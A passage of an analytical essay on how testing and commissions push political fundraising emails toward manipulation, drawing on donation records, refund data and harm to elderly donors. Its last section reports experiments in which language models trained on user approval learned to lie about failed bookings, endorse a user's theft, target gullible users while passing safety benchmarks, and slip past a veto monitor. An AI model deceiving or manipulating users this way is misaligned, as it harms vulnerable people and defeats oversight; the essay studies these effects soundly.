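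Karlan and List describe one of the few trials that observed later giving directly. A 50% match made students in Zurich more likely to give while it lasted, but over the longer run those who had received the match gave less than those who hadn't. The match was real, so disappointment at a false claim can't explain the lower giving. No published trial appears to have followed political donors in the same way.

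### Threat, rivalry and guilt

The most useful experiment on political email tested the effect of bad news. On June 30, 2014, the Democratic Governors Association emailed 660,542 people to raise money for Charlie Crist, who was running against Florida's Republican governor, Rick Scott. In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) randomly assigned half of the recipients to read that a new poll had Democrats "LEADING", 44 to 40, and the other half to read that a new poll had them "LOSING", 41 to 42. Both emails quoted real recent polls.

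| | Leading | Losing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 330,302 | 330,240 |
| Opened | 12.05% | 12.33% |
| Clicked to donate | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| Donors | 145 | 196 |
| Raised | $2,954.50 | $4,413.00 |

The losing poll brought in 35% more donors and 49% more money. The difference in donors is statistically significant, but the difference in money is only marginally so, because a few large gifts can move the total. The increase came from past donors, not new ones.

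Rogers and Moore (2014), in *The Motivating Power of Under-Confidence*, reported that "barely losing" emails raised 55% more than "barely winning" ones across two trials with over a million observations. Harvard has since removed the working paper at the authors' request. Rogers and Moore also wrote in the abstract that both 2012 presidential campaigns told supporters they were barely losing more often than barely winning, as one would expect if both had tested the two messages or correctly guessed which would raise more.

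Both versions of the email called Scott "the king of voter suppression" and warned of losing the White House in 2016, so the result shows the effect of adding bad news to an already alarming email. It also shows how testing can lead a campaign to mislead its supporters without making a false statement. If a campaign has two honest polls and sends whichever raises more money, its supporters will hear that it is losing more often than the polls justify.

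Rivalry seems to work in a similar way. When the economist Jesse Cunha's father ran for Congress in Florida, he let his son and Ned Augenblick experiment with his fundraising mail (Vedantam, 2016). Some recipients learned that a supporter of the other party had given about $30. Those who donated gave about twice that amount, as though they wanted to beat the opponent's gift (WUSF, 2016). In a field experiment by Halperin, Hassell and Ou (2023), information about what fellow partisans do also increased campaign donations. These appeals to party loyalty didn't require deception.

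*Influence of competing organisational appeals on individual donations* describes a large experiment in two Midwestern states in which negative emotional appeals raised the sender's share of donations but not the total. When two organizations both used negative appeals, the effects canceled out. Each sender's A/B test would still show that the negative version won, because the test doesn't measure what other organizations lose.

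There is much less evidence on guilt. No published trial appears to have tested a line like the one that opens Hart's email, which tells supporters that the campaign looked for their name among today's donors and didn't find it. The reminder trials are the closest, since Behavioral Scientist suggests that some people who got a second request felt annoyed and perhaps guilty. If guilt caused part of the response, it led more people to unsubscribe than to give.

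### The Upworthy headline tests

The largest public record of wording tests covers news. Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait, tested several headlines or images for nearly every story it ran. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 of these experiments, including the losing versions, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* used 22,743 of the experiments, with about 105,000 versions that readers saw more than 370 million times. The main analysis kept the 12,448 experiments in which headlines for the same story could be compared. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would have raised a typical headline's click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

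The results depend on the kind of negativity. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, while words associated with fear reduced them, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Anger had no clear effect. Moral language also reduced clicks, by more than negative words increased them. If email subject lines worked the same way, testing would discourage frightening and moralizing ones. But clicking on a story takes a second and benefits nobody else, while a donor may give money precisely because of a threat, so the Florida experiment and the headline tests could both be right.

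The evidence that withholding information increases clicks is indirect. Matias (2024) summarizes a study of 24,333 pairs of headlines in which words like "he", "she" and "they" raised click rates. Upworthy often used such words to avoid naming the person in the story, as in "What He Has To Say About Pot". But longer headlines also did better, and they usually reveal more. Nor did vaguer headlines always get more clicks. In one test, a headline that plainly described spoofers setting up a fake agency got clicks from 0.65% of viewers, compared with 0.41% for a vaguer one ending "I Laughed When I Saw Why", though a single test proves little.

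Upworthy's tests may also understate the effect of clickbait compared with ordinary headlines, because the losing headlines were usually clickbait too. Editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising few.

In a correction to the 2021 paper, Matias, Munger and colleagues warn that up to 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, may not have assigned readers at random. These tests ran between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a server that showed everyone the same version for a while before switching to the next. Matias reports that the teams behind the studies of negative words and pronouns repeated their analyses without those tests and got almost the same results.

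Upworthy's headlines got fewer clicks overall as the site aged, perhaps because readers tired of the style. Negative words could still have kept their advantage over other wording during that decline. An editor who compared headlines only within each test would then keep seeing negative ones do best and could miss that all of them were getting fewer clicks.

### How strong and stable is the effect?

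The selection model uses a correlation between manipulativeness and response, which the earlier example assumed was 0.2. The results of these trials are percentage gains, which we can convert to a correlation if we assume that half of a campaign's drafts use a device and half don't. The correlation is then half the gap between the two groups' average results, divided by the standard deviation of all the drafts' results.

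That standard deviation is uncertain. The earlier example used 20% of the average, but the 18 projected totals in the "I will be outspent" test, which was probably unusually dramatic, had a standard deviation of about 60% of their average.

| Device | Gain in response | Correlation if results vary by 20% | Correlation if results vary by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Losing" poll instead of "leading" | 35% more donors | 0.75 | 0.25 |
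| Any match instead of none | 22% more donors | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Short text-message deadline instead of a month | 13% more donors, possibly chance | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3:1 match instead of 1:1 | No extra revenue | 0 | 0 |
| More negative words in a headline | 1.5% more clicks per standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.2 is therefore plausible for bad news and for some matching offers, but too high for negative wording in general. It is still a guess for manipulativeness as a whole, because no trial has scored a campaign's drafts for how manipulative they are and compared the scores with what each draft raised. Such a score would combine devices that work with others that do nothing or backfire, so it would probably correlate less with response than the best devices do alone.

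The correlation is also unlikely to be stable. The same match raised revenue by 55% in some states and not at all in others, and a real sixfold match had no effect on New York voters. A campaign that tests on its own list can learn what works for that list this month, but a rival that copies the result may gain nothing. The trials suggest that testing would push campaigns to say they are losing, and often to offer some kind of match, but they give no reason to expect that testing alone would move campaigns from offering a 100% match to offering a 600% one.

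## What donation records and complaints show about who pays

Field trials measure how many people respond to a message or two, but finding out who gives for years, and where the money goes, requires federal records. These records cover online gifts unusually well because ActBlue and WinRed must report every contribution they pass on, however small.

### Who gives to spam PACs

Bonica's August 2026 investigation, *Hook and Squeeze*, uses more than 300 million donations from 2017 to 2025. He counted 145 Democratic-aligned spam PACs, which had raised $1.4 billion. Almost half of that came from about 138,000 people, less than 1% of all Democratic donors, who had each given to these PACs at least 100 times. He calls them "captive spam donors". The donation records don't include ages, so he matched donors' names and street addresses to a national file of registered voters. The captive spam donors'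 average age was 75.

A year earlier, Bonica had used a lower threshold in *Spam PACs Raise Money by Deceiving Seniors* and found that people who gave ten or more times had supplied $540 million since 2020. He said in KQED's radio interview *Inside the Democrats’ Campaign Spam Machine* that at least 95% of the money from this kind of fundraising comes from people 65 and older.

Some individual totals are hard to explain as ordinary generosity. An 85-year-old retiree in Oxford, Ohio, made more than 7,800 donations to Democratic causes, totaling over $648,000, more than twice the estimated value of his home. A 91-year-old woman in a senior living facility in Indianapolis gave over $250,000 in more than 25,000 donations, an average of more than seven a day even if spread over all nine years of data.

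Most captive donors give far less. Half of $1.4 billion divided among 138,000 people is about $5,000 each, or less than $600 a year. By Bonica's figures, the same people gave nearly as much again to Democratic congressional candidates. Many retirees can afford that. A donor can also reach a hundred donations with a single decision, since a weekly recurring gift adds up to that many in two years. The group probably includes people who have lost control of their giving and people who set up a $5 weekly donation and are content with it, but the records don't show which donors are which.

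The age gap between spam PACs and other groups also comes partly from how Bonica chose the spam PACs. He considered which vendors a PAC used, how much it spent on fundraising, and whether its donors were 65 or older and gave unusually often. A PAC with younger, occasional donors was therefore less likely to make the list.

His figures for candidates are less open to this objection, because he left candidates out of the classification. In the 2018 election cycle, the average donor to Hakeem Jeffries, now the leader of the House Democrats, was 54, and 21% of his donors were 65 or older. By the 2026 cycle, the average was 73, and 86% were 65 or older. Since becoming leader, Jeffries has paid more than $6 million to Sapphire Strategies, a digital firm that also works for several of the largest spam PACs. Becoming leader would have brought him donors from across the country anyway, and they may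 be older than his early supporters, but this alone seems unlikely to have quadrupled the share who were 65 or older.

About a fifth of Democratic congressional candidates hire the high-volume firms that spam PACs use. Those candidates raised $570 million from captive donors, while the rest raised $37 million, a difference of about 60 to one per candidate. Fame must account for some of the gap, since party leaders and candidates in famous races attract more money and can better afford such firms. But fame doesn't explain the fundraising of Jordan Wood, who had never held office and was polling in single digits in Maine's Senate primary. He raised nearly $4 million before he withdrew in November 2025, and paid Sapphire more than $2 million.

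### Whether anyone targets older people

Mothership's lawyers replied that older Americans are more politically engaged and better able to give, and called Bonica's age estimates unreliable. To show that donors are naturally old, they cited a study by Bonica and Jake Grumbach that estimated ages by the same method. In that study the median donor to a candidate in 2020 was 59, and Bonica points out that his captive donors, who gave at least 100 times, average 75. But frequent donors may be older than other donors whichever groups they give to. A fairer comparison would use equally frequent donors to groups that don't send such emails.

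Lawyers for the DCCC and DSCC wrote that the committees do not target the elderly and have neither the technology nor the data to do so. Bonica answered that he does not claim in his investigation that they do, since an appeal sent to a million inboxes can still draw most of its money from a few vulnerable people. A small group of responsive recipients can determine the result of a test in the same way. However, Bonica had written in a 2025 article that "The targeting is deliberate", so the lawyers were denying a claim he had published, though not in the piece they were trying to stop.

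For emails, his later position seems right, because a sender doesn't need to select recipients by age if older readers are more likely to respond to the text. Ads are different because the advertiser or the platform selects who sees them. On Facebook and Instagram, people 65 and older accounted for 70 to 85% of the views of the largest spam PACs' fundraising ads, though they are 14% of adult users in the United States. The PACs may have requested older viewers, or Meta's software may have shown older people more of the ads because they responded to them.

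Bonica published the investigation himself after two outlets had dropped it. According to Bonica (2026), in *With Fear and Favor*, the opinion section of The New York Times invited him to write the piece, checked it four times, had a data journalist replicate the analysis and scheduled it for February 17, 2026. The committees' lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter four days before that date. In May the newspaper dropped the piece, giving as one reason that it was "too investigative" for an opinion section. The Times told him that it does not hold back vetted journalism because outsiders disagree with it. The newspaper later said that nobody had fully fact-checked the piece, according to Lehmann (2026), in *Democrats Really, Really, Really Don’t Want People Investigating Their Scammy Fundraising*.

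The Bulwark, a political news site, then edited the piece for publication. Bonica (2026), in *The Bulwark Killed an Investigation into Political Fundraising Spam*, says that lawyers for Mothership and another subject demanded that the site not run the piece, and that its publisher, herself a political consultant, rejected the premise that standard industry practices warranted scrutiny. He refused a rewrite that he thought removed key findings. Most of this history comes from him, but it has little bearing on whether his numbers are right. He has released his data and code, so others can check the numbers.

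### Where the money goes

For *The Mothership Vortex*, Bonica added up the spending that a network of PACs linked to Mothership had reported to the FEC. Of the $678 million the PACs had raised from individuals since 2018, at most $11 million, or 1.6%, reached candidates, campaigns and national party committees. The network paid Mothership $159 million and spent $150 million on other consulting and fundraising, $70 million on salaries, and $22.5 million on one text-message company. All of Mothership's clients together, including candidates, paid it $282 million, a total that the article's subtitle wrongly attributes to the network alone.

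The 1.6% covers only money that the PACs handed over. A PAC that spent every dollar on its own canvassers would score zero, however many voters they reached. The network includes the Progressive Turnout Project, which reported paying a single company $19 million for canvassing. Lehmann overlooks this in writing that the other $659 million "stayed with the fundraising groups themselves".

The 2026 investigation gives a fuller breakdown for the Progressive Turnout Project and seven other PACs that share its treasurer, Harry Pascal. This network overlaps with the Mothership one but isn't identical to it. Through 2025 it raised more than $390 million from individuals, which Bonica divides as follows:

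| Use | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | $249 million | 64% |
| Canvassing, turnout programs and their staff | $100 million | 26% |
| Candidates, including independent spending to support them | $20 million | 5% |
| Administration | $20 million | 5% |

By this count, about 31% of the money went to political work. That is a poor return for donors, but nothing like 1.6%.

The Progressive Turnout Project's lawyers put its fundraising costs at $177 million and said that more than half of its budget went to contacting voters. By their cost figure, fundraising took about 45 cents of each dollar. Bonica's figure is $72 million higher, and about $48 million of the difference is Facebook ads that the group labels "digital organizing". Bonica counts them as fundraising because nearly all of them asked for money. An ad can organize voters and raise money at once, so neither label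 is plainly wrong, and the FEC has no standard terms that would settle the question.

A "scam PAC" diverts donations to its operators without supporting candidates. AARP reports that a federal grand jury in Texas indicted three men in November 2021 over two PACs that had allegedly raised some $3.5 million by misleading donors during the 2016 election cycle. WinRed wrote in an October 2020 memo that scam PACs and outright fraud were common in online political giving, "particularly on the right", and presented itself as the trusted alternative.

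### The boxes on Trump's donation page

Donald Trump's campaign, WinRed's biggest customer, took repeat donations from people who didn't know they had agreed to them. *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*, a New York Times investigation republished by the Australian broadcaster SBS, describes how the campaign's donation page changed. Around March 2020, the campaign added a yellow, pre-checked box that read "Make this a monthly recurring donation". In June it tried a second pre-checked box, which staff called the "money bomb", to take an additional donation. In September it changed the first box from monthly to weekly. By October, up to nine lines of bold text came before the words that disclosed the weekly withdrawals.

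Stacy Blatt, a 63-year-old in hospice care who lived on less than $1,000 a month, gave $500 that September. The campaign withdrew $3,000 from his account in less than 30 days, and his rent and utility payments bounced.

Before the second box became permanent in mid-June, Trump's committees and Joe Biden's had each refunded about 2.2% of their online donations for the year. Over the rest of 2020, Biden's rate stayed the same, while Trump's rose to 12.3%. In the last two and a half months of the year, Trump's committees and the Republican National Committee issued more than 530,000 refunds worth $64.3 million, compared with 37,000 worth $5.6 million on Biden's side. They returned another $12.8 million in the first half of 2021, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Donation Tactics Led to Millions in Refunds* (2021). The Times compared the refunded money to an interest-free loan from supporters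 when the campaign most needed it.

WinRed answered that every donor got at least one email before a repeat donation and could easily get a refund. It also said it had adopted a tactic that ActBlue used first. ActBlue said it had begun phasing out the boxes except where groups explicitly asked for recurring gifts, but both Democratic congressional committees kept using them. A Trump spokesman pointed out that donors had formally disputed only 0.87% of the card transactions.

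In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) estimated how much money the pre-checked weekly boxes brought in. They studied 16 of the 20 campaigns with the most donations in WinRed's reports. Eight, all Republican, added a box at different times before the 2020 election, and the other eight never did. The researchers compared the two groups before and after each change to separate the effect of the boxes from any general rise in giving as the election approached.

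Within a week, the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% to 10.1%. The box brought in an estimated $43.5 million, or 10.6% of everything those campaigns received after adding it. Donors didn't offset this by giving less in other ways. Refunds of weekly donations rose by $2.9 million, while refunds of ordinary donations didn't change, which suggests that some people had started a series by accident. The $43.5 million estimate covers only the switch to a weekly box, so it excludes money raised by the money bomb and the earlier monthly box.

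The campaigns refunded about 7 cents of every extra dollar, so a test that subtracted refunds would still have favored the box by a wide margin. Most of the extra donations may have been intentional, or donors may not have noticed them or known how to get the money back. In a small pilot experiment by the same researchers, about half of the participants who made a purchase through a similar box did not notice they had.

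People who had already started one weekly series of donations learned to uncheck the box, and by the fourth week it had no detectable effect on them. It still affected people who had never started a series, and it affected small donors more than large ones. The tactic can therefore keep working as long as new donors keep arriving, even if experienced donors recognize it.

The history of the boxes is also better evidence of escalation than any collection of emails, because one campaign made the same device harder to notice in several steps within eight months. Testing played some part, as the campaign kept the money bomb box after trying it around Trump's birthday and having its biggest day of online donations up to then. But the campaign could have known without testing that people overlook fine print, since marketers had long used such boxes to sell magazine subscriptions. It made the boxes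 more aggressive as it ran short of money.

### Complaints from donors and their families

The New York Times' *How Deceptive Campaign Fund-Raising Ensnares Older People* (2021) opens with William Vaughan Jr., a former NASA scientist who died in December 2020 at 90. His son then found political charges on his last credit card bill. According to Raw Story's *'Kid in a candy store'*, which summarizes the investigation, both parties' fundraisers took in money from unsuspecting older people, and 56% of the online contributions that WinRed processed in that cycle came from retired donors. With so many retired donors, WinRed would get many complaints from older people even if they were no easier to mislead than anyone else. Posner and colleagues found no age difference in the effect of the weekly box, but they had to guess ages from zip codes and could easily have missed one.

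In 2024, CNN looked for harmed donors in both parties. Its reporters used campaign finance data to find the largest and most frequent donors, then contacted more than 300 of the top elderly donors and their families. In an interview carried by KTVZ, they said they had collected dozens of stories. One 80-year-old man with dementia had given $449,000 through WinRed. His son, who told CNN that his father "had no idea", spent weeks canceling cards and disputing charges and recovered about $151,000, according to Being Patient's *DONATE NOW*. On the Democratic side, The Independent describes a 78-year-old woman who had unknowingly given $200,000 and who limited her showers and canceled her long-term insurance to save money.

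These cases show that the harm is sometimes ruinous, but not how common it is, because CNN started with the people who had given the most.

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) come from a wider group. Between January 2022 and June 2024, the agency received 803 complaints about WinRed and 120 about ActBlue. If ActBlue still handled about twice as much money as WinRed, as it did in the 2020 cycle, donors complained about WinRed around 13 times as often per dollar. Raw Story's *GOP donation texts got 80-year-old dementia patient to blow entire life savings* quotes CNN's conclusion that Republican candidates were using "more aggressive and predatory tactics than those used by Democrats". Press coverage of Trump's boxes may also have prompted more people to complain about WinRed.

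The 923 complaints in two and a half years are very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of refunds in 2020 alone. A donor who believes the emails has no reason to complain, and one with dementia may not be able to. In several of the cases above, nobody noticed until a relative read the bank statements. Because the people who lose the most are among the least likely to complain, complaints can't restrain a sender much.

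### Do these tactics drive other donors away?

Bonica argues that repeated appeals burn out donor lists, and cites Republicans as an example. After flooding supporters with appeals for several cycles, Republicans raised less from small and mid-sized donors in 2024 than in 2022, even though presidential elections normally bring in more money than midterms. That drop is consistent with burnout.

It could also have other causes. Prices had risen sharply, and retired people on fixed incomes may have cut back. Republican donors may have felt less urgency about the 2024 candidates, or decided that they had already given enough to Trump. Comparing the parties helps only a little. Democratic donors had also faced inflation and years of manipulative emails, yet small gifts to Democrats surged when Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the candidate in July 2024. Enthusiasm for a candidate can evidently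 outweigh both high prices and fatigue with the emails, at least for a few months.

Rising costs are another possible sign of burnout. Bonica estimates that fundraising consumed 8 cents of each Democratic campaign dollar in 2008 and more than 50 cents by 2024. Donor burnout would raise costs, but so would more senders competing for the same ads and addresses. The 2008 figure may also be unusually low because Barack Obama's supporters needed little persuading that year.

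The spam PACs' income doesn't suggest that they are running out of donors. Over four months in late 2025, they raised 33% more than in the same period of 2023. But 58 new ones had started raising money after the 2024 election, so the total could have grown even if each older PAC was raising less from its list. Bonica describes these groups' approach as "hook and squeeze" rather than "churn and burn", because the donors who matter most to them stay. Other donors may still burn out, like the listener who wrote to KQED that she hated the messages and had stopped giving.

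Donation records are a poor way to find people like her. They show when a donor's gifts end, but not whether the donor got tired of the emails, lost interest in politics, ran short of money or died, and in a group with an average age of 75, several percent die each year. They also don't show who was on a list and never gave. A stronger study, which nobody appears to have published, would follow donors of the same age and giving history, some whose favored candidates hired a high-volume firm and some whose candidates did not, to see which group stopped giving sooner.

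### Testing or consultants' pay

Bonica once assumed that a long series of A/B tests had produced the style. He wrote in 2025 that he had changed his mind after reading about scams aimed at older people, which also use false urgency, guilt and fake official notices. In his view, the fundraisers adopted methods that scammers had already shown to work.

Testing could still explain the resemblance. Scammers also try different scripts and repeat the ones that bring in money, so if they and fundraisers each keep what works on similar people, they could arrive at similar messages without copying each other. Fundraisers may also have borrowed a trick from scammers and kept it because it did best in their tests.

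Commissions could explain the manipulative style even if nobody tested the emails, since an experienced consultant can guess that false deadlines will bring in money. The New Republic describes how much of the money from Amy McGrath's 2020 Senate race in Kentucky went to campaign professionals in fees and commissions, and how the operation then shut down and its staff moved on. They had no board of directors to answer to and no reason to care what the donors would think in 2022.

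For a single email, though, a commission and an A/B test lead to the same choice of text. Suppose Ellen Hart's firm takes 15%. It would earn $4,320 if the email from Megan raises $28,800 and $2,700 if the plain one raises $18,000, so it wants to send Megan's email. A campaign that looks only at the six-hour totals wants the same. Donation records can't show whether the email was chosen to increase the firm's commission or the campaign's total.

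The campaign and the firm have different incentives on costs. If Hart spends $100,000 on ads that bring in $90,000, her campaign loses $10,000 and also owes the firm $13,500. The firm profits from an ad program that its client should have stopped. The way firms are paid therefore explains these PACs' high fundraising spending better than testing does. Bonica puts that spending at 70 to 75 cents of each dollar in 2025. The PACs may still recover some of it later if the new donors keep giving, and Bonica chose these PACs partly for their high costs.

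The $159 million paid to Mothership is 23% of what its PAC network raised, well above the 15% commission that InfluenceWatch reported. The payments may include ads that the firm bought for its clients, or the firm may have charged some clients more than 15%. The filings list the amount and a brief purpose for each payment but not the contract terms, so they don't show why the share is higher.

Mothership's principals co-founded the PAC End Citizens United in 2015, so their tie to this client went beyond commissions. The PAC spent roughly $20 million on the firm's services through 2023, and for a time the same people were both client and vendor. A client like that is unlikely to object to the emails. The PAC says that Mothership has had no say in its decisions since 2016 and that the business relationship ended more than three years ago. According to Bonica, the PAC then hired other vendors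 and kept sending spam. This suggests that Mothership's fees alone were not the cause, although the new vendors may be paid in the same way.

Quotations that Courier Newsroom collected from campaign staff better fit the explanation that testing selects these emails. One staff member said the group's board disliked the emails, "but when we try more meaningful content it doesn't work as well". Another said, "We have haters because this message raised $90,000." These people worked for the clients and, as far as the quotations show, took no commission, yet they still put the response to the emails ahead of their own side's objections.

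The strongest evidence that this style of email doesn't depend on commissions comes from the DCCC, which was already using it when Mothership's founders, Greg Berlin and Charles Starnes, ran its digital program. They were then staff of the committee that received the money, so commissions can't have been the reason for the style, though they later gave Berlin and Starnes a good reason to sell it to others.

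## Experiments that train language models on audience response

Donation records can't separate the effect of testing from the effects of commissions and copied templates. Experiments with language models come closer to isolating it, because researchers can train a model only on an audience's choices, with no commissions or rival campaigns' emails involved, and compare its text before and after. But the model still starts with patterns from the human writing it was first trained on, which presumably includes a good deal of advertising and political email.

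### Training on the message an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the experiment that most resembles a campaign's A/B test. They had language models write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, short speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose and discarded the other.

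The researchers trained two models this way: Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta. Both are small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the 20 people in the audience. In a second kind of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the two versions. The researchers then tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A model that had learned nothing useful would win half the time.

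GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, flagged misleading texts. It flagged sales pitches that might break US law against deceptive commerce, and speeches and posts that contained "disinformation", defined as any number or statistic missing from the source text. This definition covers true figures from outside the source text but not lies without numbers.

| Job and model | Flagged before training | Win rate, trained on winners | Flagged | Win rate, trained on winners and comments | Flagged |
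|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 50.1% | 1.43% | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 56.3% | 2.41% | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 52.4% | 6.97% | 53.0% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 54.2% | 6.41% | 54.9% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 55.4% | 3.97% | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 52.8% | 6.64% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

In their abstract, El and Zou pair some of these gains with harms from different training runs. They set a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from training on winners alone, which raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, they set Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric. The training that produced Llama's gain raised its disinformation by 26% and its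 populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the mismatch doesn't always exaggerate the harm.

The percentages also make small changes look large. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two of the runs it flagged the same share as deceptive before and after training.

Qwen's social media posts changed much more. Out of 1,024 posts, the number with an added figure rose from about 17 to 49, and the counts hardly varied between grading runs. One post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. But the same training reduced Llama's count from about 80 posts to 57, even though Llama's posts also became more popular. The two models' counts ended close together, perhaps because this audience liked a moderate number of figures, but two models are too few to tell.

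Populist phrases such as "take back" became more common in both models' speeches, rising from 27% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama. A candidate can use such phrases honestly, so this is a change in tone more than in truthfulness. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts stayed below 2% throughout.

Misleading text can't account for most of the gains in popularity. Even if each of Qwen's extra posts with an added figure had won every vote instead of half, they would explain only about 1.6 points of its 7.5-point gain. This fits the selection model's assumption that manipulativeness and response are only weakly correlated.

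It is also unclear whether the audience's choices caused the added figures. Training a model on its own writing may change how it writes, whichever texts the researchers keep. In terms of the Price equation, the experiment measures the total change and not selection alone. Comparison with a model trained on randomly picked messages would isolate the effect of selection, but El and Zou compare their trained models only with untrained ones and with each other. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to doubt that selection was the cause. Training on winning pitches raised misrepresentation by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15, while the model's pitches sold almost no better than before.

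El and Zou checked one of their results with real people. They paid participants to compare two pitches for each of 49 products, one by the untrained Llama and one by the Llama trained on winners and comments. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. Chance alone would rarely produce such a result if all 925 choices were independent, but they came from only 38 people.

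The trained model's pitches appealed to real buyers, but probably not because they were deceptive, since at a rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 would have contained a misrepresentation.

### Approval from users who can be led

A year earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was the first to show that a model can learn outright manipulation from users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy of the model usually played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model to imitate its replies in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid those in the worst-rated sixteenth. They then began the next round with the changed model, much as campaign writers begin their next drafts from the last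 winning email.

The simulated users were "gameable", meaning that the model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. In one setting, a user wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

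In a therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gave high ratings when the model supported what they wanted to do. One user was a pharmacist with a lottery habit who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan "clever" and gave advice on how to hide it.

Other users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The simulation gave users who went ahead a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this unrealistic. In political conversations, the model tended to agree with users before training, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

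All of this took only a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behavior with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Many people who talk to a chatbot about a drinking problem would not reward it for encouraging them to drink. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement, and users who would not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It could tell the two groups apart from notes on each user's character, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

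The model could also use subtler clues. In further tests, half of the users were gameable. When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red but not to those who liked blue. When nothing distinguished the users at the start, the model learned to tell them apart during the conversation, though less accurately, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

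This makes the harm harder to notice than in email. A manipulative email goes to the whole list, and some recipients will complain or show it to a reporter. When a model manipulates only the 2%, the other users do not see the manipulation.

Standard safety tests can miss it too. Williams and colleagues tested their models on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all.

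### Two remedies that backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety-training examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the benchmark scores. In the therapy setting, a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer when it still encouraged people to harm themselves.

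The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that also trained the model to avoid the vetoed replies. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The vetoes stopped the model being trained from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

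The vetoes failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often missed subtle nudges. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed. An honesty rule for campaign emails could have both problems. An editor who removes every false sentence before a test may leave in the most misleading true ones, and testing would then favor them.

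The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's message. The researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasons, so the explanations are weak evidence of what produced the advice.

### Persuading real people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 76,977 British adults took part in studies of how well 19 models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and were compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used another model and professional fact-checkers to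 assess 466,769 of the models' claims.

One method used 56,283 conversations to train a scoring model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted score. This amounts to testing the replies against a predicted audience response instead of a real one.

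In open Llama models, the method increased the average opinion change by about a third, adding 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The study's training methods increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

Similarly, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, but often less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

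OpenAI's own training of GPT-4o made a bigger difference than the scoring model. The March 2025 version, which came out a month before the update that flattered users, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI trained either version, so they don't know what caused the difference.

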